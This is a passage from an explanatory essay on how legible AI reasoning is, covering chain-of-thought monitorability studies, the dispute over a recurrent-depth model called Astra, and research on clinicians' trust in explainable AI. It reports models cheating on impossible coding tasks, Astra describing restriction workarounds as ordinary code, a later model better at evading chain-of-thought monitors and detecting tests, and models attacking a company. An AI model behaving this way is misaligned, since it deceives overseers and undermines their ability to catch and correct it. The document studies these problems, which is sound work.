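A trace that gave the answer in its first line would also score well, so the researchers recalculated the scores using only the text before the correct answer first appeared. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. They also measured how evenly the help was spread through the trace. A trace scores badly on this measure if the small models tend to get their first right answer at the same point, such as the very end.

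Across models and subjects, more accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility. The correlation was −0.39, which is fairly weak, and the results for individual models are mixed:

| Model | Problems solved | Rank for transfer utility, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 |
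| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |

Across the 12 models in Roytburg and colleagues' study, the simple rank correlation between overall accuracy and transfer utility is only about −0.17. They write in their abstract that the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest in transfer utility, which fits the two GPT-OSS models. But Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate, ranked first and third, and Magistral Small, a model of middling accuracy, ranked last. So a developer can apparently train a strong model without losing this kind of legibility, although the most accurate model in the study had lost much of it.

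Longer traces generally helped the small models more. OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens on average, over eight times as many as Google's Gemma-3-12B, which ranked seventh. But length doesn't explain the link with accuracy, since adjusting for it barely changed the correlation. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 ranked high with long, repetitive traces, but they scored poorly on how evenly the help was spread.

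### Does it help a monitor?

A trace that helps a weak model finish a problem might not help it spot a mistake. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues had small models judge whether complete traces were correct. Some traces contained mistakes the strong models had made themselves. In others, the researchers used a larger model to insert a wrong answer partway through and carry it to the conclusion.

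On maths problems, small monitors raised fewer false alarms about models with high transfer utility. When Phi-3-Mini monitored work with inserted errors, the correlation between transfer utility and the share of its warnings that were justified was 0.90. Natural errors were harder to catch for some models than for others. On a combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms, where 1 is perfect, monitors scored 0.85 on DeepSeek-R1's natural errors and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. They scored 0.63 on those of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, although it solved fewer problems than GPT-OSS-120B.

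The benefit was smaller on logic puzzles, and on science questions it disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. A small model can recheck a line of algebra, but it can't tell from the text whether a claim about a protein is true. Clear reasoning is therefore not enough when the reader lacks the necessary knowledge, and the same may be true for a patient reading a model's account of a diagnosis.

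Ordinary training is unlikely to correct the problem by itself. The researchers tested three reward models, including one that scored individual steps, and found that among correct traces, the scores had almost no relation to transfer utility. Process supervision may therefore reward correct steps without rewarding a trace for including all the steps a weaker reader needs.

The study did not use human readers, who may struggle with different things than a small language model does. It also left out closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because their developers release only summaries of their reasoning.

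### Paying for longer reasoning

OpenAI, which could study its own closed models, reported in December 2025 that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. Its researchers built 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In some, they planted a hint, as in the faithfulness tests, and checked whether a monitor could tell that the hint had influenced the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify which of a few possible solutions to a maths problem the model had used. In a third type, the monitor had to predict something about the output, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task.

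They scored each monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it caught by the share of innocent cases it cleared. A monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flagged everything would score 0 because it would clear no innocent cases.

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final output. OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early on and then changed little. The researchers warned that two runs were a small sample and that much larger runs might turn out differently.

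Larger models could also be harder to monitor, because they do more computing for each token and can therefore do more of their reasoning without writing it down. To test this, OpenAI trained a series of models whose initial training differed in computing power by a factor of about 100. It found that a smaller model doing more reasoning was often about as capable as a larger model doing little, and easier to monitor.

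The company would have to pay for the extra reasoning. Suppose each token takes 10 units of computing power on the large model and 2 on the small one. If the large model writes 500 tokens and the small one 4,000, the total rises from 5,000 units to 8,000. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax. The company also gives up a little ability compared with letting the large model reason for longer, and users may wait longer for an answer. The legibility tax in prover-verifier games was a loss of accuracy, whereas this tax is mostly extra computing power.

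The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the medium-sized models did not fit the trend. OpenAI also measured ability only in maths, science and coding, the subjects on which it had trained the models. But there is clear commercial pressure to keep reasoning short. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, points out that longer reasoning could considerably raise costs and delays for companies that handle millions of requests.

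Follow-up questions may take less computation, since a company can ask them only when an answer looks suspicious. OpenAI tried asking models afterwards whether they had made real use of a hint or done anything "sketchy". This helped monitors, especially when the original reasoning was short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply without the new chain of thought, so the reasoning revealed more than the reply did. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

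### Recurrent depth

Developers can also let a model do more work before it writes each token. Geiping and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). In an ordinary transformer, information passes through each layer once on the way to the next token. With recurrent depth, it passes through some of the layers several times:

1. The first layers turn the text so far into internal numbers.
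2. A middle block of layers transforms these numbers. The result goes back into the same block, which transforms it again, and this repeats for a set number of loops.
3. The last layers turn the final result into a probability for each possible next token.

The number of layers that information passes through is

first layers + (loops × layers in the block) + last layers

A model with 10 first layers, 20 in the block and 10 at the end has a depth of 40 layers if it runs the block once. If it runs the block four times, its depth is 10 + 4 × 20 + 10 = 100, although it still stores only 40 layers. The intermediate results are lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, so this is a form of latent reasoning, meaning reasoning that a model never writes out as text.

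Recurrent depth increases a model's opaque serial depth, so the model may need to write less. The 100-layer model described earlier had to write at least nine tokens for a task of 1,000 steps. If looping let it take 500 steps in one pass, it would need to write only one token.

The design still carries no more from one token to the next than an ordinary transformer does, so hidden work can't build up indefinitely over a long answer. But developers can change the number of loops after training. Geiping and colleagues' model, Huginn, used 64 loops effectively even though it had rarely run that many during training. This flexibility became important in the argument about Astra.

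### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) collected reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the decision to use this design "potentially reckless". He noted that after OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened.

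Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting harder, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that urged developers to measure and report monitorability.

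Part of the alarm came from confusion about how looping works. Kahn wrote that a looped model's only output in ordinary language is its final answer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, objected that looping doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning. The loops happen before the model produces each token, and nobody can read the work an ordinary model's layers do at that stage either. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger model without loops.

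On this argument, reusing layers hides no more reasoning than adding layers does. A model that runs 32 layers twice has the same depth as one that runs 64 layers once, and each must write down its results after the same number of steps. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that the looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing layers restricts what the second pass can compute.

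The argument is sound for two models of equal depth, but it doesn't show that their depths will stay equal. Deepening an ordinary model means training a larger one, which is slow and expensive. Deepening a looped model might only require more loops and a little more training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that Pachocki's statement was consistent with OpenAI having set a "dial" low for now. Others worried more about rival companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other developers might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to help create an industry standard.

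Whether competition would push developers to use more loops depends on how much the extra loops help. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which would be a strong incentive. Raschka describes a less dramatic example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44. This saves memory but nearly doubles the computing needed for each token. Its developers found that two passes gave the best trade-off, because further passes brought almost no improvement and made training much slower. Nanbeige is a small model, though, and the trade-off could be different for a model as large as Astra.

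A factor of two could also matter more than it sounds. Geoffrey Irving, who had been asking experts in circuit complexity about limits on depth, reported that such a limit is useful only if it is very low. The forum post cites an earlier estimate that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The researchers who made the estimate are not confident in the exact figure, and the post's author expects extra loops to help less than extra layers. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth either, so outsiders can't check the comparison or work out how deep Astra is.

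### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI published its own measurements on 3 September, as it began to release Astra. It compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using three kinds of monitor. One received the chain of thought but not the model's actions, another received the actions and output but not the chain of thought, and the third received everything.

Astra was harder to monitor from its chain of thought at most lengths of reasoning, and generally harder to monitor from its full record. According to OpenAI, most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra was also more likely to write almost no chain of thought, or none. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of equal length, which fits the earlier finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

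This comparison shows where much of the problem comes from, but it understates the difference users would see, because they typically choose how hard a model should try, not how many tokens it should write. When both were set to medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and was less monitorable in almost every test.

When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, Astra could also complete many more tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it could complete this way might have grown about tenfold. OpenAI said it had no plans to offer customers a setting that turns written reasoning off.

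In some tests the decline remained even when Astra wrote at length. One of these tests added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning often gave what looked like an independent argument for them. A doctor reading that reasoning could have missed the opinion's influence, as in the earlier example of the patient who guessed that she had flu. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so someone who read only the final answers would have been better informed with Astra than with Sol.

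In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Sol tended to state outright that it was getting around a restriction, while Astra often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI did not take this as proof that Astra was deliberately hiding anything. A monitor can read such a passage, but it has to know what the code does to see that the description is misleading.

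OpenAI released Astra anyway because its other tests suggested that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. It also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary-looking text. This finding supports the argument of Korbak and colleagues that a task is easier to monitor when a model can't do it without writing. But there are fewer such tasks as models become able to do more without writing. Some of the evidence that Astra behaves well also comes from reading its chain of thought.

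### Four causes

In November, OpenAI published the study of causes that Pachocki had promised. According to Inc. Russia, it covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, used two indirect measures. The first was how much a model can do without a chain of thought. The second was controllability, since some models can alter their written reasoning when instructed to do so. They examined four factors:

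| Factor | What it can increase |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text | Ability without written reasoning |
| Architecture | Ability without written reasoning, for some changes |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability |
| Training data that other models generated | Controllability |

They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

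perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If it raises the probability to 1/2, perplexity falls to 2. Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing out their steps.

This makes the trend hard to stop. Pretraining aims to predict text better, so developers can't forgo lower perplexity without losing much of what makes new models more capable. A ban on recurrent depth would not remove this cause, which supports Pachocki's claim that monitoring would be getting harder anyway. But the critics were right that design can contribute, since some architectural changes also helped models reason without writing their reasoning down.

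OpenAI had said in September that it was quite confident Astra's architecture had not caused its rise in controllability. The November results are consistent with this, because they link architecture to the other measure. They also add to the December 2025 finding that reinforcement learning had done little harm, which came from directly measuring how well monitors did over two training runs. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, which could cause trouble without lowering a monitor's score in ordinary tests. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning even though OpenAI was fairly confident that nobody had rewarded or penalised the chain of thought to any significant extent.

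Neither measure directly shows that a monitor will fail. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Wang, Low and colleagues call their measures imperfect but still conclude that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent.

### After Astra

OpenAI had written in September that it would let monitoring weaken further only up to some limit, unless it found new ways to show that a model would behave well in unfamiliar situations. Its options included monitoring a model's internal states and training models to confess to misbehaviour.

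GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, reports that it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring "in some tests". It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Mowshowitz expects chain-of-thought monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, if it doesn't already. He accepts that, at least for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

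## Whether human-like reasoning helps people judge an AI's answers

A doctor might prefer an AI that reasons as she does, trust it and understand its explanations, yet accept its wrong answers as readily as its right ones. Preference, trust, comprehension and judgement are separate outcomes, and researchers who measure one may learn little about the others. Judgement matters most for safety, because a doctor who trusts an AI more without judging its answers any better will accept more of its mistakes.

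### What people say they prefer

Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States and excluded eight who had finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three kinds of AI, described as equally accurate. One could not accurately explain its decisions. The other two could, but one reasoned like a person and the other in an unfamiliar way. Most participants (86.6%) could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the AI that reasoned like a person.

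Participants needed to imagine only one situation to answer yes, so this was a low bar. They then chose an AI for each of 16 tasks. A statistically significant majority chose the human-like AI for five of them, including advice on moral dilemmas, decisions about bail and the choice of military targets. People leaned towards the AI with unfamiliar machine reasoning for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging credit card fraud. For weather forecasts and scheduling meetings, they leaned towards the AI that couldn't explain itself.

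The survey's wording may have inflated the preference for human-like reasoning. Participants read that the human-like AI resembled "a thoughtful, informed person" and that the other system's reasoning could feel "unfamiliar or foreign". Some may have preferred the human-like AI because they wanted careful, well-informed decisions. A more neutral survey could describe both systems as careful and well informed, and vary only how familiar their reasoning was.

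The survey's ranking question came closer to this, because the top three choices were all easy to understand. Participants ranked human-like reasoning higher even when they couldn't modify it, which suggests they would give up some control for familiarity. The choices did not include a human-like AI that was hard to understand, so the ranking can't show whether they would also give up clarity.

Participants also rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would affect their trust. When the stakes were high instead of low, the rating for a clear explanation rose by 0.80 points. The rating for deciding as the participant would want rose by 0.37 points, the smallest increase of the five.

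Assuming equal accuracy helps isolate the preference for familiar reasoning, but it removes the hardest part of choosing between two real systems. A hospital would have to find out how accurate each system was, and its doctors would have to notice when the one they liked was wrong.

### Trust without better diagnoses

Clinicians often trust an AI because it agrees with them. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, one participant saw no reason to distrust the model because "everything fits with my own clinical judgment". *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, based on interviews with patients and primary care staff in Sweden, also reports that alignment with clinical expertise influenced trust.

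Summerville and colleagues reached a similar result in *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025). According to Keswani and colleagues, both military triage experts and people recruited online in this study were more willing to trust an AI, and to delegate decisions to it, if they thought it made medical decisions as they would. This supports the claim that people will delegate decisions to an AI that reasons like them, but it doesn't show that they would notice when the AI made a bad decision.

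Skin cancer is a better test because a biopsy can show whether the diagnosis was right. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built an AI that gives reasons a dermatologist would recognise. Fourteen dermatologists marked 3,611 images for features such as black dots near the edge of a mole, or grey patterns. A network learned to detect these features, and the system diagnosed melanoma when it found at least two that suggest melanoma. It then listed the features and outlined them on the image.

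In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and reasons:

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Adding reasons raised the clinicians' trust in the AI by about 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. Their accuracy and their agreement with wrong answers also rose, but both increases were small enough to be due to chance. The true effect on agreement with wrong answers could have been anything from a slight fall to a rise of 11 percentage points, so the study doesn't establish that the reasons made clinicians more gullible.

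Well-placed trust would also be lower when the AI was less confident in its answer. In the last phase, the clinicians could see the AI's confidence, but their average trust score was 6.95 when it was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain.

The clinicians saw either familiar reasons or none, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of having any explanation. Chanda and colleagues came closer by comparing the features the AI found with those each clinician chose when working alone. They measured overlap as twice the number of shared features divided by the total number the two listed. If a clinician lists two features, the AI lists three and they share one, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. The average overlap was 0.27, compared with 0.28 between pairs of clinicians, so the AI's reasons resembled a clinician's about as closely as another clinician's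 did.

When clinicians and the AI gave the same diagnosis, greater overlap was associated with slightly more trust. Keswani and colleagues cite this in support of human-like AI, but the correlation was only 0.087, so overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust. Agreement about the diagnosis made a much bigger difference, with trust averaging 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the AI and 4.80 when they didn't.

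### Whether readers follow the reasoning

Researchers have tested whether people understand the explanations for under 1% of AI explanation methods, according to an estimate that Keswani and colleagues cite from *"Explainable" AI Has Some Explaining to Do* (2025), by Siu and colleagues. When researchers do run such tests, even experts often misunderstand the explanations.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps in a chain of thought led to later ones. They removed one sentence from a model's reasoning, left the rest unchanged, and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. Readers then had to pick the influential sentence from four earlier ones, with the beginning of the model's new sentence as a hint.

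In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model writes at one point that each sprint is 60 metres. Of the four options for the source of that statement, the one that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing the obvious source, an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the distance, made no real difference.

Eighty graduates answered 50 such questions, based on school maths problems that most educated adults could solve. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody got half the questions right. People with scientific training or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did those who took longer. The graduates scored 37.8% on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9%, worse than guessing, on reasoning by Qwen-3. On half the questions, at least half of the graduates chose the same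 sentence, but it was right only about 40% of the time.

These results count against using a chain of thought to work out what caused a model's answer, but people may still be able to follow the argument. The model could still read the 60-metre distance in the original question, so it didn't need the sentence that restated the distance. A reader who chose that sentence may have understood the maths without knowing what the model's next words depended on. Levy and colleagues also tested only AI-written reasoning, and readers might do just as badly with notes written by another person.

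Reasoning that helps a model can also be hard work for a reader. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained four fairly small models to answer questions about overlapping dates, such as where else a man had worked while he was employed by a certain university. They used four kinds of reasoning text as training examples, and asked 100 people to rate them. Each person saw five examples of one kind and rated them from 1 to 5:

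| Reasoning text | Helped me understand why the model reached its answer | Mentally demanding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summary by another model | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanation by another model | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Short steps produced by a program | 4.86 | 2.31 |

Training on DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning gave the best accuracy for three of the four models, but readers found this text the hardest to follow. They rated the program's steps best, which only identified how the dates were related and stated the relevant fact. DeepSeek's long, meandering text is arguably closer to how a person thinks aloud, so reasoning that resembles human thought isn't necessarily easy to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), a shorter paper on the same study, recommends that developers produce explanations for users separately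 from the text they use to train models.

The ratings measure how well people felt they understood, which may differ from how well they actually understood. Readers of the summaries said the text helped them see why the model reached its answer. But GPT-4o-mini, a different model, wrote the summaries after DeepSeek-R1 finished, and readers had no way to know if the summaries left out something important. The ratings also don't show whether any of the texts would have helped readers notice a wrong answer.

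### Persuasion or better judgement

An explanation can persuade people partly because they fill in what it leaves out. Chanda and colleagues describe this problem in heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI. If the map highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will probably assume that the AI used it. The AI might instead have reacted to a ruler or a surgical pen mark in the same area. Chanda and colleagues' own system names the feature, which at least gives her a claim she can check against the image.

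People may also forgive an AI's errors more readily when they think it follows ethically sound rules, according to evidence cited by Keswani and colleagues. This could keep people using a useful system after an occasional mistake, but it could also keep them relying on a bad one for longer.

Even an improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that people have become better judges. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and there are only two possible diagnoses, so a doctor who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one. These are three ways she might respond:

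| | Right answers she accepts | Wrong answers she accepts | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| An explanation that persuades her | 90% | 80% | 76% |
| An explanation that helps her judge | 85% | 40% | 80% |

The persuasive explanation improves her accuracy by four points, although she now accepts more of the AI's mistakes. She benefits because the AI is usually right. If she used a less accurate AI and accepted its answers just as readily, the same explanation would make her results worse.

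A follow-up study found that explanations improved accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, gave 76 dermatologists 16 images each and tracked their eye movements. The dermatologists' accuracy averaged 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its reasons. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The researchers suggest that accuracy may have improved in this study but not the first because the AI was more accurate, participants had fewer other tasks, and the system showed only the explanation it was most confident in.

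The dermatologists always saw the images without the reasons first, then the same images with them, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a second look. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely because radiology research suggests that doctors remember medical images poorly. But the dermatologists could have improved with practice even if they didn't remember the images.

The published figures suggest that the improvement came more from extra trust in the AI than from better judgement. When 25 dermatologists using a dedicated eye tracker saw the AI's reasons, their agreement with it rose from 342 of 400 cases to 355, and their correct diagnoses rose from 336 to 345. They must therefore have accepted 11 more of the AI's right answers and two more of its wrong ones. If the AI was wrong about as often as in its earlier tests, the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers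 both rose by three to four percentage points. However, the numbers are small, and this group's gain in accuracy could easily have been due to chance.

A study this size has little chance of measuring how well people catch the AI's errors. The AI scored 86.5% in testing, so each dermatologist probably saw only about two wrong answers.

The AI alone also scored higher than the 82.7% that the dermatologists achieved with its help, although they saw only some of the test images. Keswani and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro and colleagues, as evidence that people working with an AI don't always do better than either would alone.

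### When the doctor and the AI agree

If clinicians trust an AI because it agrees with them, it matters how much that agreement is worth. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time, there are two possible diagnoses, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%

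Now suppose the AI reasons more like the doctor, so the same cases tend to mislead both of them. Each is still right 80% of the time, but both are wrong in 12% of cases and both are right in 72%. They agree more often, but the chance that a shared answer is right falls to 0.72 / 0.84, or 86%. If they always made the same mistakes, a shared answer would be right 80% of the time, the same as the doctor's answer alone.

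Human-like reasoning could therefore make people trust an AI more while making its agreement less informative. This risk is plausible because people and models already tend to get the same questions wrong in Arthur's study of choosing the best explanation, though two people can reason similarly and still make different mistakes.

The eye-tracking study suggests that doctors would be least likely to catch these shared mistakes. When dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis, their eyes came to rest on the screen about 20 times per image if they disagreed with it and 14 times if they agreed. Adding the AI's reasons raised both figures by about three and left a similar gap.

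An AI whose weaknesses differed from the doctor's would disagree with her more often, which would give her more cause to look again. An explanation she understood could then help her decide whether she or the AI was right. If the AI's explanation cited black dots near a mole's edge, she could look for them, while a score based on thousands of pixel values would give her nothing to check. The ideal assistant might find evidence in ways the doctor wouldn't, then present it in terms she could verify.

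### An experiment that would tell

The evidence so far is better at showing that familiar reasoning increases trust than that it makes the trust warranted. The second dermatology study leaves open the possibility that it does both, but neither study compared familiar reasons with unfamiliar ones. A direct test would need two systems that give the same answers for different reasons, as the two kidney rules did on ordinary cases:

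1. One system would diagnose moles from the features dermatologists use. The other would use measurements of colour and texture that no dermatologist would normally consider. Both would state their reasons truthfully and at similar length, and the researchers would use only cases on which the two systems gave the same diagnosis.
2. The researchers would randomly assign dermatologists to see the familiar reasons, the unfamiliar reasons or no reasons. Everyone would have a short training session, so that unfamiliar reasons would not also be unexplained ones.
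3. Each dermatologist would record a diagnosis, see the AI's answer and then make a final decision. If each saw 100 cases, 20 with wrong AI answers, the researchers could measure how often people caught errors. Some wrong answers would come with a visible flaw, such as a feature that wasn't in the image, and others with reasons that looked sound.
4. The dermatologists would also rate their trust and predict whether the AI would be right on new cases.

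If familiar reasons led people to accept more of an AI's answers, both right and wrong, the reasons would mainly be persuasive. The reasons would have improved people's judgement if people accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. If people also got better at predicting how the AI would do on new cases, that would show they had learned where it was likely to fail, which they would need to know before letting it decide alone.

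Because both systems would make the same mistakes, this experiment would isolate the effect of the reasons they give. But it would not measure any harm from an AI that shares its user's blind spots. A second experiment would have to let each system make its own errors and check whether doctors who used the human-like one still made better decisions overall.

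## Whose reasoning should be the standard

An AI that reasons exactly like a doctor will repeat the doctor's mistakes, so developers who want human-like AI have to decide which human reasoning they mean. A descriptive standard is how people actually reason. A normative standard is how they should reason according to logic and probability theory, and an endorsed standard is the reasoning they accept after reflecting on it. The three often agree, but they can differ widely, as a short question about a medical test shows.

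### A positive test for a rare disease

One person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a test for it is positive in 5% of healthy people. If someone tests positive and the doctor knows nothing else about them, what is the chance that they have the disease? *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) describes a study that asked physicians this question. Of the physicians, 45% answered 95%, and only 18% gave the correct answer, about 2%.

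Assume that the test catches every real case. Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive, so only one positive result in 51 is real. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.0196

The physicians who said 95% ignored the base rate, how common the disease was. They may have confused the share of healthy people who test positive (5%) with the share of people testing positive who are healthy (98%).

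A machine that followed the descriptive standard would answer 95%, like the largest group of physicians. A hospital would want that answer if it were trying to predict how its doctors will misread a new test report. The normative standard requires 2%. Under the endorsed standard, the right answer is the one the physicians would accept after seeing the count of 51 positive results, which for most of them would presumably be 2%.

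A physician might also, on reflection, question the base rate. She rarely tests people at random, and if 10% of the patients she tests have the disease, the same formula gives 69%. She can use Bayes' rule to combine the numbers, but it doesn't determine which group of people the base rate should come from.

The descriptive standard is also less definite than it looks, because people's answers depend on how the question is worded. In one study that Johnson and Tubau report, 72% of participants were right when the question gave counts of people instead of percentages. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found success rates near 50% with counts and 16% with probabilities. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* reports a lower success rate with counts of this kind, which are called "natural frequencies."

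*Bayesian reasoning in residents’ preliminary diagnoses* points out that most of these experiments resemble algebra problems, so they may reveal little about how doctors use what they know of a disease's prevalence. But surgeons who worked through clinical scenarios also neglected base rates to varying degrees, according to *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*. In one scenario, a patient had a 5% chance of a broken wrist bone before a scan. The scan detects 85% of fractures and clears 75% of healthy wrists, so a positive result raises the chance to only about 15%.

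### Shortcuts and limits

Some psychologists think it is unfair to judge people by a standard that ignores how little time and memory they have. Herbert Simon, who helped write the early theorem-proving programs, called rationality within such limits "bounded". Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a more exact version, resource rationality, in which a good way of thinking gets the best results after subtracting the time and effort it takes. According to *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, part of this approach began in AI research as a way for programs to allocate limited computing power, and Lieder and Griffiths then applied it to people.

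Suppose a doctor's chance of a correct diagnosis rises with each minute she spends on a case, but each minute costs her other patients as much as six percentage points of accuracy would be worth. A machine faces the same cases, and a minute of its time costs only one point:

| Minutes | Chance of being right | After the doctor's costs | After the machine's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 64 | 69 |
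| 2 | 80% | 68 | 78 |
| 3 | 85% | 67 | 82 |
| 4 | 87% | 63 | 83 |

The doctor should stop after two minutes, although she would be right more often if she continued. In the simulations in *Pause before action*, the benefit of thinking also levels off while its downsides keep growing.

There is evidence that people's shortcuts can be efficient. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a model of how people judge an unfamiliar game with a more expert model. The human-like model ran about 700 times faster, and its judgements still correlated well with optimal play. Online chess players also seem to think for longer when more thought is likely to help.

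But this doesn't show that human shortcuts in general are close to the best available. A common argument is that evolution found good shortcuts because working out the ideal answer each time would take too long. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* replies that finding the shortcuts is itself intractable, so this account only moves the difficulty from the individual to evolution.

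Even if human shortcuts suit people, they may not suit a machine. *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* explains that theories of this kind hold a way of thinking to be optimal for a particular mind with its own processing limits. In the table, the machine should keep going for at least four minutes. A doctor might judge a disease by the few past cases she remembers best, and *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* suggests that reasoning from a small set of especially good examples could produce human-like biases. A machine that can search every record in the hospital doesn't need to rely on such a sample. It has other limits, such as the cost of each token it writes, which would justify different shortcuts.

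Some of the defence of simple rules also applies to machines. Gigerenzer has argued that simple rules can predict better than complicated ones when data are scarce, because a complicated rule is more likely to fit chance patterns in the few cases available. And if a doctor has only two minutes to check a machine's reasoning, a short rule that she can check might serve patients better than a long calculation that is slightly more accurate.

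### Adjusting rules and judgements

The endorsed standard needs a procedure for reflection, and philosophers have a well-known one. In 1955 Nelson Goodman asked what justifies the rules of logic. According to the encyclopedia article *Reflective Equilibrium*, he held that people justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and justify the rule by showing that it agrees with the particular inferences they accept. This reasoning is circular, but the rules and the inferences can be used to correct each other.

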